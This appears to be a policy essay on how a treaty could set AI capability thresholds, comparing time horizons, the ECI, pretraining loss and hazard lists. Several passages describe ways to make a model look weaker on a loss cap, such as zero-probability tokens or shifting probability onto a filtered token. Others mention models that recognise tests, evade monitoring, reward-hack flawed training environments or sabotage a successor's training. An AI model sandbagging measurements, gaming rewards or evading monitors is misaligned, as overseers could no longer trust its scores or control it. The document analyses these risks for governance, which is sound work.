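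METR's update of 20 November 2026 added tasks that would take people far longer, and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse where success depends on judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. The full title of the update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), ends with the warning that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

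The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But people differ a lot in speed, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two workers would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting the people who tried a task and failed raised horizons by 28 to 47%. An error that affects all models equally doesn't change the trend, so forecasters can tolerate it, but it matters for a treaty because the threshold would be an absolute number. If horizons were off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, a model measured at 40 hours could have a true horizon anywhere from 17 to 92 hours, a range that covers about ten months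 of progress at METR's faster rate.

### Does one factor explain the differences between models?

A single score makes sense only if models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others. Statisticians check this with factor analysis or the closely related principal component analysis. Both methods find a few underlying quantities that can reproduce a large table of scores, and calculate how much of the variance, or spread in the scores, each quantity explains.

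The first factor usually explains most of the variance in models' benchmark scores. *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (Ilić, 2023) analysed 1,232 models from one public leaderboard and 88 from another, and found that one factor explained 85% of the variance. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) studied roughly 80 public models on standard benchmarks, and found that the first component explained about 80% of the variance and the first three together about 97%. The second component mostly captured mathematics and reasoning, and the third captured programming.

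Not every such analysis found one dominant factor. *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities* (Burnell et al., 2023) identified three factors (reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling) in the results of 29 models on 27 tasks. Epoch AI's component analysis, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (Burnham, 2025), found a second component besides general capability. It separated models that are good at long practical computer tasks but weaker at vision and mathematics from models with the opposite profile. Anthropic's Claude models were the clearest examples of the first kind.

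These percentages probably overstate how well a single scale describes models. Many of the 1,232 leaderboard models were slightly altered copies of the same few networks, so the sample contained far fewer independent cases than its size suggests. A table that includes both tiny and huge models will also show a very large general factor. Similarly, general fitness predicts who will run and swim fastest among ordinary people, but it is little help in telling Olympic runners from Olympic swimmers. A treaty's strictest threshold would fall among the leading models, which are close together in general ability and differ more in their specialities.

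A general score can hide differences between frontier models in particular fields. Epoch AI also calculates an ECI for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, on the same scale as the general index. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by two points on the general index and has a record 170 in mathematics, but scores 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scores 167. A treaty with a threshold of 165 on the general index would cover Astra but not Fable 5.1, even though Fable 5.1 is better at software engineering.

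The gap can be much wider for narrow models. Epoch AI acknowledges that highly specialised models, such as virology model A in the earlier example, may get low scores despite being very capable in their own field. These factor analyses can't show how often that happens with dangerous abilities, because they cover ordinary subjects such as mathematics and coding. Establishing how general scores relate to hazards would require separate evidence.

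### Are the steps on the scale equal?

Epoch AI describes its scale as linear, meaning that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150. But the equal steps come from the formula, which sets the extra capability needed to climb from 50% to 73% on a benchmark equal to that needed to climb from 73% to 88%. A curve with a different shape could fit much the same scores and keep the models in the same order but change the gaps between them, and the test results would not show which gaps were right.

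Physics has a theory that gives a degree of temperature a meaning beyond the thermometer, but no such theory exists for AI capability, and the two leading measures differ greatly on the size of the same advance. Time horizon rose by 426 minutes from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, more than the 293 minutes that all AI research had achieved up to Opus 4.5. On the ECI, the same step was five points, from 150 to 155, compared with a rise of 24 points from GPT-4, which scored 126 in March 2023, to Opus 4.5. It seems unlikely that one version update was a bigger advance than everything before it, but no measurement rules that out.

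The time people need for a task may grow exponentially with its difficulty, so time may be a less natural unit of capability than it looks. A mathematician may need a minute for a problem that takes a student a day, but few people would conclude that the mathematician is 1,440 times better at mathematics. If difficulty works this way, a steady gain in ability would produce exponential growth in the time horizon.

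Epoch AI replies that even if an index is linear, other quantities need not be linear in it, and that when it launched the ECI, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. That conversion still holds. At 14 points a year, the horizon should double 2.8 times a year, or every 130 days, which is almost exactly METR's figure. So the two measures agree on the order of models and the pace of change, and differ only in whether they make the change look steady or explosive.

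That disagreement matters less for a treaty than for a forecast. To decide whether a model is above or below a threshold, inspectors need only the order of the scores, which stays the same however the scale is stretched. The objection does count against rules that rely on distances between scores, such as a limit of ten points' growth a year or a requirement that safeguards double with every tier. Tiers at 140, 150 and 160 would also not necessarily be separated by equal gaps in capability, so negotiators would have to justify each boundary separately, by what models at that level can do.

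### How the choice of tests shapes the score

Adding ten programming benchmarks to the index would raise the scores of models that are good at programming, even if the models stayed the same. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet too easy. These criteria are sensible for a research index, but they don't include danger, and a treaty body might choose quite differently. The choice of tasks can also change METR's estimates. When METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days.

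The most disputed case is the apparent acceleration of 2024. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, and notes that this roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a growing focus on reinforcement learning. But researchers released many new benchmarks in the same period, mostly on mathematics, coding and problems with several steps, where reasoning models do best. These benchmarks may have stretched the upper part of the scale just as the new models reached it. Epoch AI's best reply is that METR's time horizon also accelerated, by 40% in October 2024. This supports Epoch AI's finding, but less strongly than it seems to, because METR's tasks also combine very short, simple ones with longer ones that require many steps.

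Developers also choose which test results to publish, and they tend to pick their best. They can train for well-known benchmarks too. Epoch AI counters selective reporting by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards, which publish unflattering results as well as good ones. It has no equally good way to counter training for the test, and it sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively. Many of those developers are Chinese, so the scale in a treaty between the United States and China could have an error that favours one side's models.

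Benchmarks also saturate: the best models get nearly full marks, so the test can no longer separate them. Epoch AI's formula predicts that a model with an ECI of 162 would score 97% on ARC-AGI and one with 166 would score 99%. That four-point gap represents more than three months of progress, but a few badly worded questions could hide the two-percentage-point difference in scores. An index handles saturation better than a single test because Epoch AI can add harder benchmarks while the old ones still anchor the bottom of the scale, which has no maximum. But this requires someone to keep writing harder tests, and METR acknowledged in January 2026 that even its enlarged set had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do.

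These tests may not resemble work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own office. None of the models, including the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), met Epoch's standard for employees. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with those that OpenAI and Google report from their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

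Part of that difference comes from the extrapolation, and part from real workplaces, where instructions are vague and nobody can check the result automatically. The difference is a good reason not to write "can do a month's work unsupervised" into a treaty based on a benchmark, but it is a weaker reason to reject a threshold, because the models that score highest could still be the most capable in real workplaces.

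### Drawing a boundary between tiers

Suppose negotiators agree that inspections begin at an ECI of 160. In the data of September 2026, the intervals of seven models included 160, and no model's interval was entirely above it. The number of models under inspection would depend on a rule that the figure 160 does not supply:

| A model counts as above 160 if … | Models above |
|---|---|
| its whole 90% interval is above 160 | 0 |
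| its best estimate is above 160 | 4 |
| any part of its interval is above 160 | 7 |

The best estimate is the obvious compromise, but it treats a model at 160.1 differently from one at 159.9, even though the measurement is not precise enough to distinguish them. The last rule is the cautious one, covering any model with at least a 5% chance of being above the boundary. Because the top models' intervals extend about three points to either side, this rule takes effect roughly three months earlier than the best estimate would.

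These rules also affect how developers behave, because more test results usually narrow a model's interval. If a model counts only when its whole interval is above the line, its developer gains by withholding results to keep the interval wide. Under the cautious rule, which counts a model when any part of its interval is above the line, the developer gains by submitting to more tests. But the cautious rule can be unfair to a model that few people have tested. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max has a best estimate of 144 and an interval from 141 to 158, so a line at 155 would include it, although it is probably far below.

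A workable treaty could treat uncertain scores differently depending on how burdensome the duty is. Declaring a model takes little effort, so the treaty could require it for any model whose interval reaches the boundary. For heavier duties, such as a ban on release, the treaty could impose a temporary hold on such a model while inspectors run more tests, in case a dangerous model happened to score low. After a deadline, the best estimate would decide, so that the developer doesn't wait indefinitely for certainty that the tests cannot give.

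Negotiators would also have to decide which calculation counts, because a model's score can change even if the model stays the same. Epoch AI fits all models together, so each new batch of results can move old scores. In an earlier fit, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0. By September, Fable 5 was ahead, with 162.5 against 161.7 for GPT-5.5 Pro. If the boundary between classes had been 162, Fable 5 would have changed class without any further training. The intervals moved even more, with the upper end for GPT-5.5 Pro falling from 170.3 to 164.9.

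Freezing the list of benchmarks and the formula would stop this drift, but the benchmarks on a frozen list saturate within a year or two. The treaty body could instead recalculate scores on fixed dates and define each boundary by a reference model, such as "more capable than GPT-5". That boundary would keep its meaning if the scores were rescaled. The treaty body would also have to specify the reference model's settings, because a model that works longer on each problem can do more, even though Epoch AI's tables give GPT-5.5 the same score at low and very high effort. An inspector also has to know which version the developer must submit.

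## Can text-prediction loss serve as the common scale?

A treaty body could avoid arguments over which version of a model to test by measuring the pretraining loss of the raw network, before any post-training or tools are added. This requires no exam questions or human volunteers, only a text that the model has never seen. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed pretraining loss as a common measure for AI companies. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, replied in December that a limit on loss would have serious drawbacks.

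### How to calculate loss

A language model reads text in fragments called tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each point it gives every possible next token a probability. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate". The tester does the same for every token in the text, takes the natural logarithm of each probability, reverses the sign and averages the results:

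loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Here N is the number of tokens, and p₁ is the probability the model gave the first one. Suppose a text has four tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 90%, 60%, 50% and 10%. Their losses are 0.11, 0.51, 0.69 and 2.30, and the average is 0.90. Most of the total comes from the last token, which the model predicted badly. If the model had given that token 20% instead of 10%, the average would have been 0.73.

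Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 0.90 gives a perplexity of about 2.5, which means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between 2.5 equally likely tokens. Models always rank in the same order on both measures, and people often say "perplexity" when quoting the loss.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) explains why such a simple number might track intelligence. Pachocki argues that AI techniques aimed at particular abilities mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one process, training a network to compress a very large body of text. Compression and prediction are equivalent because a program can store a token in fewer bits if it gave that token a higher probability. In principle, a model with a loss of 0.91 could store the test text in 1.3 bits per token, and a model with a loss of 0.76 could store it in 1.1.

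### Pachocki's common limits

OpenAI has tracked this measure privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Since GPT-3.5, it has measured loss on samples of its own code that it keeps out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures Pachocki released. The last column converts each loss into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gave the correct token.

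| Model or range | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began to produce major results in mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
| The range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | about 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% |

The steps in loss look small compared with the differences in what these models can do, and we can't tell from the loss alone which step will matter. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a review of the proposal.

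*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) reproduces the central passage, in which Pachocki similarly concedes that he does not know what will emerge at the next step, between 0.68 and 0.70, and that developers may not be testing for it today. He also expects today's auditing methods to work less well by then, and models to become better at recognizing when they are being tested. His uncertainty about what will emerge is part of his argument for a general scale, since a limit on loss would apply even to an ability that no tester had thought of.

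Pachocki proposes that developers agree on a first limit, using perplexity "and other measurements". They would commit not to cross it until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. One such milestone could be a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Further limits would follow, each with its own milestone. He envisions an industry standard, but states could put the same rule in a treaty.

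The first limit might apply very soon. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026. OpenAI would need 2.7 years to get from 0.76 to 0.70 at the slower rate, but less than five months at the faster one, which is hardly long enough to invent a new way to monitor AI, let alone negotiate a treaty.

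Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, put the idea in more political terms on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, quotes the OpenAI piece's two principles. The first is that "there should be evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". The second is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Downes considers this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

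That is too harsh, because a limit that a company may pass only after meeting a demanding condition can still hold it back for years. But that depends on who judges whether the company has met the condition, and The Rupture Brief points out that the essay names no outside verifier or government overseer. Loss is also an odd fit for the first principle, because someone would still have to work out how a model with a loss of, say, 0.70 on OpenAI's code compares with a human expert.

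### A cap that stops the weaker model

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. His first objection to using it as a limit is that it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. He supports this by comparing several models' loss with their scores on Anthropic's internal capability index. That index, like Epoch AI's, puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models. The last column applies a hypothetical cap that forbids loss below 0.89.

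| Model | Loss | Anthropic's index | Under a cap of 0.89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 | Allowed |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 | Allowed |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 | Allowed |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 | Stopped |

The cap would stop GPT-4.5 and allow o3, although o3 scores 12 points higher. GPT-4.5 predicts text better, but o3 had far more reinforcement learning. Any cap between 0.876 and 0.902 would give the same result.

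A different cap would not solve the problem. A cap of 0.903 would stop o3 but still allow o1, which also outscores GPT-4.5. A cap of 0.905 would stop all four models, including GPT-4o, by far the weakest. No cap on loss could stop o1 and allow GPT-4o, because the two have about the same loss, even though o1 scores 15.5 points higher on the index. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have almost the same loss as each other but score 130, 133 and 140.

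These cases are difficult for a loss-based scale because they come from a period when OpenAI's pretraining had almost stopped improving. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in loss despite being almost three years apart, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and reasoning. A 2023 treaty that set its limit at a loss just below GPT-4's would have missed most of that progress.

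By early 2025 some policy researchers were warning that rules built around pretraining were becoming obsolete. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) cited growing evidence that pretraining might be "hitting a wall", while laws in the United States, Europe, Britain and China largely assumed that it was the path to more advanced AI. Progress in pretraining then sped up again. Mowshowitz describes the improvement in loss from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 as a huge leap. So over less than four years, a treaty would have missed most of the early progress if it measured only pretraining, and an important part of the later progress if it ignored pretraining.

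### How much would a cap on loss slow progress?

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much better newer models are than older ones with the same loss. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, measured the loss of the pretrained network behind each one, and fitted a formula that predicts a model's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from that loss and its release date. The formula accounts for 90% of the variance in ECI scores.

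At a fixed loss, the ECI rose by 6.9 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about 52% of the yearly gain would have occurred without any improvement in text prediction. If a treaty froze loss at the level of a model with an ECI of 150, then after two years at 6.9 points a year, a model with the same loss would score about 164, higher than any model in Epoch AI's table of September 2026.

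Ivanov concludes that a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of AI progress, if his result also holds for the leading closed models. He is unsure whether it does, especially once a cap has left post-training and longer reasoning as the only ways to improve. Companies would then put more money and talent into these methods, which could raise the 52%. But post-training might also bring smaller and smaller gains if it always had to start from a network of the same quality. Nobody has tested which would happen, and it can't be determined from 19 models released without a cap. Halving the pace could still be very valuable to governments that want more time, as Ivanov acknowledges, but they could not treat the cap as a limit on ability.

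The text-prediction loss of OpenAI's models began to fall about seven times faster in early 2026, but the ECI trend shows no such break. Before then, the best ECI was rising by about 14 points a year and OpenAI's loss was falling by 0.022 a year, so a fall of 0.01 went with a rise of roughly six points. If the index has kept its pace, the same fall now goes with a rise of about one point. The comparison is rough because the ECI trend includes other companies' models, but it suggests that negotiators can't convert loss into a level of ability at a fixed rate.

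Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a possible explanation that METR published on 5 December for the gap between OpenAI's perplexity and capability measures. METR hypothesizes that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Loss measures one prediction at a time, but a model taking a mathematics test can write pages of reasoning before it answers. Those pages improve its answer without changing its loss. In the essay, Pachocki already accepts that chain-of-thought reasoning does not reduce perplexity.

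### Raising the loss on purpose

Kaplan also objects that a developer could make the loss worse without making the model weaker. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports his argument that changes to the training method could do this at almost no cost. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so one Z in the test text makes its loss infinite, even if the model is extremely capable.

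A developer could also, less obviously, reduce every probability by 13% and assign the remainder to a meaningless token that it filters out in use. This adds −ln 0.87, or 0.14, to the loss. A model with a loss of 0.76 would then appear to have a loss of 0.90, close to GPT-4's, although it would still rank the real tokens in the same order. An inspector would probably notice this particular trick by looking at the probabilities, but would miss it if the developer reported only the final loss.

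Davidmanheim agrees that sabotage on a known test text would be easy, but thinks that loss is harder to manipulate than most other plausible measures. That may depend on whether a developer wants its model to look strong or weak. Getting a better loss on text the developer has never seen requires a better model, so loss is a good measure of progress when a company wants its model to look strong. A treaty limit gives the company a reason to make its model look weak, and loss is much easier to manipulate in that direction.

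### Would a cap lead to more dangerous training?

Kaplan's third objection is that companies under a cap on pretraining would rely more on reinforcement learning. The Rupture Brief quotes him as warning, "That may be a more dangerous path." In reinforcement learning, models practise in artificial environments, and if a flaw in an environment lets a model score well by cheating, training rewards the cheating. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has thousands of these environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

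Lorica (2026), citing Anthropic's post, adds in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that companies could use the waiting time to find better ways to train models. Zach Stein-Perlman similarly objects, in a comment on Davidmanheim's post, that knowledge of better algorithms would accumulate during the pause, and that the pause would probably end abruptly if another country stole that knowledge. He would prefer a cap on computation.

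It is unclear how much the cap would change companies' behaviour, because they already invest heavily in reinforcement learning without one. A treaty could also limit reinforcement learning directly, for example by capping its computation, as MIRI's draft does for post-training. Kaplan's argument is therefore strongest against a cap on loss alone. Pachocki's proposed limits would also use other measurements, but they would then rely mostly on those measurements to stop a model like o3.

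凤凰网 lists three things that Kaplan would track alongside loss:

- the model's overall capability at the end of all its training
- its ability to evade monitoring
- how much AI is speeding up AI research

The first is a general capability scale, and the others could be entries in a hazard-specific list. Kaplan chose them with a particular danger in mind, AI that improves itself without human oversight. He therefore starts with a general scale and ends with a short list, much as MIRI's draft added exceptions to its limit on computation. His list doesn't cover biological weapons, so a treaty concerned with them would need more entries.

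His proposal answers part of a complaint from Mowshowitz, who wrote a few days earlier that Anthropic preferred capability tests but had not named a concrete alternative to loss. But the capability index in Kaplan's comparison is Anthropic's own. If a treaty used it, Anthropic would be grading its competitors, and they would have good reason to refuse.

### Can companies compare their losses?

Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve with his reply, but the curve can't show whether Anthropic or OpenAI is ahead. oaoage explains that each company measures loss on its own code, so readers can compare only the slopes of the two curves. One company's code may be more repetitive than the other's, and therefore easier to predict.

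The companies also divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage of 600 characters equally well, so that each has a total loss of 117 over the whole passage. One company divides the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 180:

| | Company A | Company B |
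|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the passage | 130 | 180 |
| Total loss | 117 | 117 |
| Loss per token | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Loss per character | 0.195 | 0.195 |

A cap of 0.70 per token would stop company B's model and allow company A's, even though neither is better at prediction. Dividing the loss by characters instead of tokens removes the difference. Yo Shavit, Boaz Barak and Joshua Achiam defended the proposal on the day it appeared, saying that OpenAI was not suggesting a specific rule and that adjustment was not hard. Ivanov's study supports the second point, since he put 19 models on a scale that does not depend on how they divide text. Davidmanheim's remaining complaint is diplomatic, that a company that wants a common rule in good faith should not leave its rivals to explain why the rule needs adjusting to be fair. That would matter even more between two governments that suspect each other's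 motives.

A shared test text would remove the other obvious difference, but the text would have to be new. Developers who had already seen it could train on it to make their models look stronger, or sabotage their results to make them look weaker. Ivanov used only text that appeared after his models' training data ended. A treaty body could do the same by commissioning new text for each round of tests. It could also run an old reference model on each new text to check whether it was easier or harder to predict than the last one.

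Negotiators would still have to agree on what kind of text to use. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is partly an artefact, because OpenAI tests on code and has been training its recent models on more of it. Ivanov's results make this less worrying, because his main estimate hardly changed whether he used a mixture of web text, code or miscellaneous material. But estimates from individual collections of text sometimes differed more, and his sample did not include OpenAI's closed models, so Ord could still be right about the curve.

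Testing every model on the same text also can't correct for differences in training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on collections of text from different years. They did not compare the models by their loss on a fixed text, since a model may do well simply because its training data resemble the test. They used ten fairly easy benchmarks instead and accepted noisier results. In a treaty, a test text in English would probably favour American models over Chinese ones, and a test text in Chinese would do the reverse. Using a balanced mixture of the two languages would be as much a political compromise as a scientific one.

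Even with a perfect test text, measuring pretraining loss would require more access than running a benchmark. Inspectors can run a benchmark by asking a finished product questions, but to measure loss they need the raw network and the probabilities it gives to each token. They would also have to confirm that the developer had not given them an older or deliberately damaged network. Kaplan's post raises the possibility of placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Those evaluators could run the test and report a single number without removing the model or code from the company.

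That access would give inspectors an earlier warning, because a developer can measure loss throughout pretraining, while most capability tests require a finished model. A treaty could require developers to pause training as soon as the loss neared an agreed level. It would also need a separate test after reinforcement learning to catch models like o3.

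## How would a list of specific hazards be written and tested?

A hazard-specific listing starts from a harm, such as a deliberately caused epidemic, and is based on how much a particular model would help someone cause it. AI companies have written lists of this kind for themselves since 2023, in frameworks that commit them to add certain protections once a model reaches a certain level of dangerous ability. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, counted twelve companies that had published one. The frameworks are voluntary, but lawmakers have begun to build on them. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice must supply one, and California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. These frameworks are the closest thing to a draft annex that treaty negotiators could start from.

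### The parts of an entry

A complete entry names a harm, the people a model might help, how much help is too much, a test that measures the help, and the duty that follows. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, includes an entry for known types of chemical and biological weapon:

| Part | Anthropic's entry |
|---|---|
| Harm | A chemical or biological weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage |
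| Actor | Individuals or groups with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree |
| Uplift | The model can "significantly help" them to make or obtain the weapon and use it |
| Test | None named |
| Duty | Filters on dangerous answers, controls on who may bypass the filters, constant attempts to break the safeguards, and security against theft |

Changing one part of an entry can change which models it covers. A model that is very useful to a recent graduate may be no use to a specialist, so an entry about specialists would leave it out. The choice of actor also affects the duty, because security that stops a lone thief won't stop an intelligence service. Anthropic's second entry covers new types of weapon. The actor in that entry is a well-funded team, and Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt much stronger security.

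Drafters also need a rule for which harms deserve an entry. Karnofsky (2024) proposed several criteria in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign-policy institute. There should be a plausible route from the ability to the harm, and some chance that the ability will arrive fairly soon. The harm should be very large, with a nontrivial chance of more than $100 billion in damage or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion. The protections should be costly or slow to build, since developers can adopt cheap ones at once. Fraud might not qualify, because early losses could lead banks to spend more on detection before the damage became large enough.

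Karnofsky used his criteria to choose six "tripwires", or abilities that should trigger protections. Two are about chemical and biological weapons, two about cyberattacks, one about mass persuasion and one about AI research. The paper discloses that Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and, through the marriage, has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Governments might therefore want to repeat the selection themselves.

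### How the wording differs

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. The table summarizes the 2025 wording of the High level for biology and the Critical level for the other two hazards.

| | Known biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattack | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significantly helps people with a basic technical background | No threshold | Could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or the pace of AI progress doubles |
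| OpenAI | Gives novices meaningful help | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human intervention, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal | Fully automates AI research, or a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |
| Karnofsky | Advises a college-educated person as well as a human expert could, with a substantial chance of success | Brings a middling state's cyber programme up to the level of the best, or dramatically speeds up the discovery of valuable flaws | Does all the work of a top company's main research teams at a similar cost, or dramatically speeds up progress |

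Google's 2024 framework, which Karnofsky quotes, covers a model "capable of significantly enabling a non-expert to develop known biothreats". Google DeepMind's September 2025 revision puts more weight on consequences, with levels for biology and cyberattack that refer to help that would add expected harm on a severe scale. It also has a level for a model that could automate the work of any Google team that improves AI.

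The biological entries all describe roughly the same danger and differ mainly in the words they use to express degree. Karnofsky's is the easiest to test because it compares the model with a human adviser and refers to the person's chance of success, both of which a tester can measure. If an entry uses only the word "meaningful", the tester must first decide what it means.

The cyber entries differ much more. Anthropic's list has no threshold for cyberattack, although OpenAI gave a model its highest classification for this ability in September 2026. A treaty that copied Anthropic's list would have no cyber entry for that model. OpenAI's entry concerns attacks that the model can carry out alone, whereas Karnofsky's first cyber tripwire concerns a model that helps a state.

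Entries about uplift also need a baseline for comparison. Suppose each new model makes a novice 1.2 times as likely to succeed as its predecessor did. If testers compare each model only with the one before it, no single release looks alarming, but after ten releases the novice is 1.2¹⁰, or about six times, as likely to succeed. Anthropic avoids this problem in its entry for new types of weapon by comparing the model with a world in which the best AI models are those of 2023. That entry, the most exact in the policy, covers weapons with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19. A model qualifies if it lets a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes do work that would otherwise require one of a few hundred leading specialists.

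Unlike the other entries, those for AI research partly measure a company's progress rather than a model's ability. Anthropic defines a doubling in the pace of progress as two years' progress in one. If a normal year brings a ninefold gain in effective computation, which combines more chips with better algorithms, a doubled year would bring a roughly 81-fold gain (9 × 9). The policy compares the current pace with the fastest pace reached without much help from AI over at least three generations of models. It also requires that automation be a plausible cause of a large part of the speed-up.

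An earlier version of this entry referred to compressing two years of progress into one, and Anthropic found that people could also read this as doubling its researchers' productivity. The two are very different, since doubling research effort doesn't necessarily double progress. Anthropic corrected the text within six weeks. Amending a treaty would take far longer, and a state that preferred the weaker reading could insist on it in the meantime.

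Even the corrected entry depends on a measure of "aggregate capabilities", so this item on a list of hazards needs a general capability scale. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 points a year, and doubling that rate would mean 28 points a year. That calculation relies on the distances between scores, which are the least reliable part of any such index.

Anthropic's entry for autonomous operation depends on how people use a model as well as what it can do. It covers systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and at least a moderate ability to pursue goals and deceive. The fear is that such a system could sabotage its developer's work, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. The same model could fall under this entry when an AI company uses it but not when a travel agency does, so inspectors would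 have to examine workplaces as well as models.

### Testing for biological weapons

The biological tests that are easiest to run are questions, often multiple-choice, about laboratory methods and the properties of pathogens. Like other tests that are easy to run, they are reassuring when a model scores badly but do not prove that a high-scoring model is dangerous.

Karnofsky therefore suggests that drafters begin with a "limit eval", the hardest and most realistic test that anyone could run. For biology, this might be a trial in which novices use a model to attempt safe laboratory tasks as difficult as making a weapon, while a control group works without one. Testers can then design cheaper tests of skills that the full task requires. A model that fails a cheaper test would probably fail the full one. If a model passes the full test, nobody has a better way to find out whether it is dangerous,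 and Karnofsky argues that developers should assume a strong possibility that it is.

The Nth Country Experiment is an old precedent. The Lawrence Livermore Laboratory in California asked physicists who had just finished their PhDs to design a nuclear weapon without access to secret information, to find out how much protection secrecy provided. Karnofsky also proposes giving some participants a human expert as a remote adviser. Testers could then measure how much help a model as good as an expert would provide, before such a model exists.

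*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a large laboratory trial run in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work with the leading AI models of the time or with only the internet. The participants attempted harmless tasks that stood in for steps in working with viruses. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

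This is reassuring about those models and those novices. The novices probably had less trouble knowing what to do than doing it by hand, which a question-and-answer test would never reveal. But the interval includes both a lower success rate with the models' help and one more than two and a half times as high as without it, and today's models are much more capable.

### Testing for cyberattack

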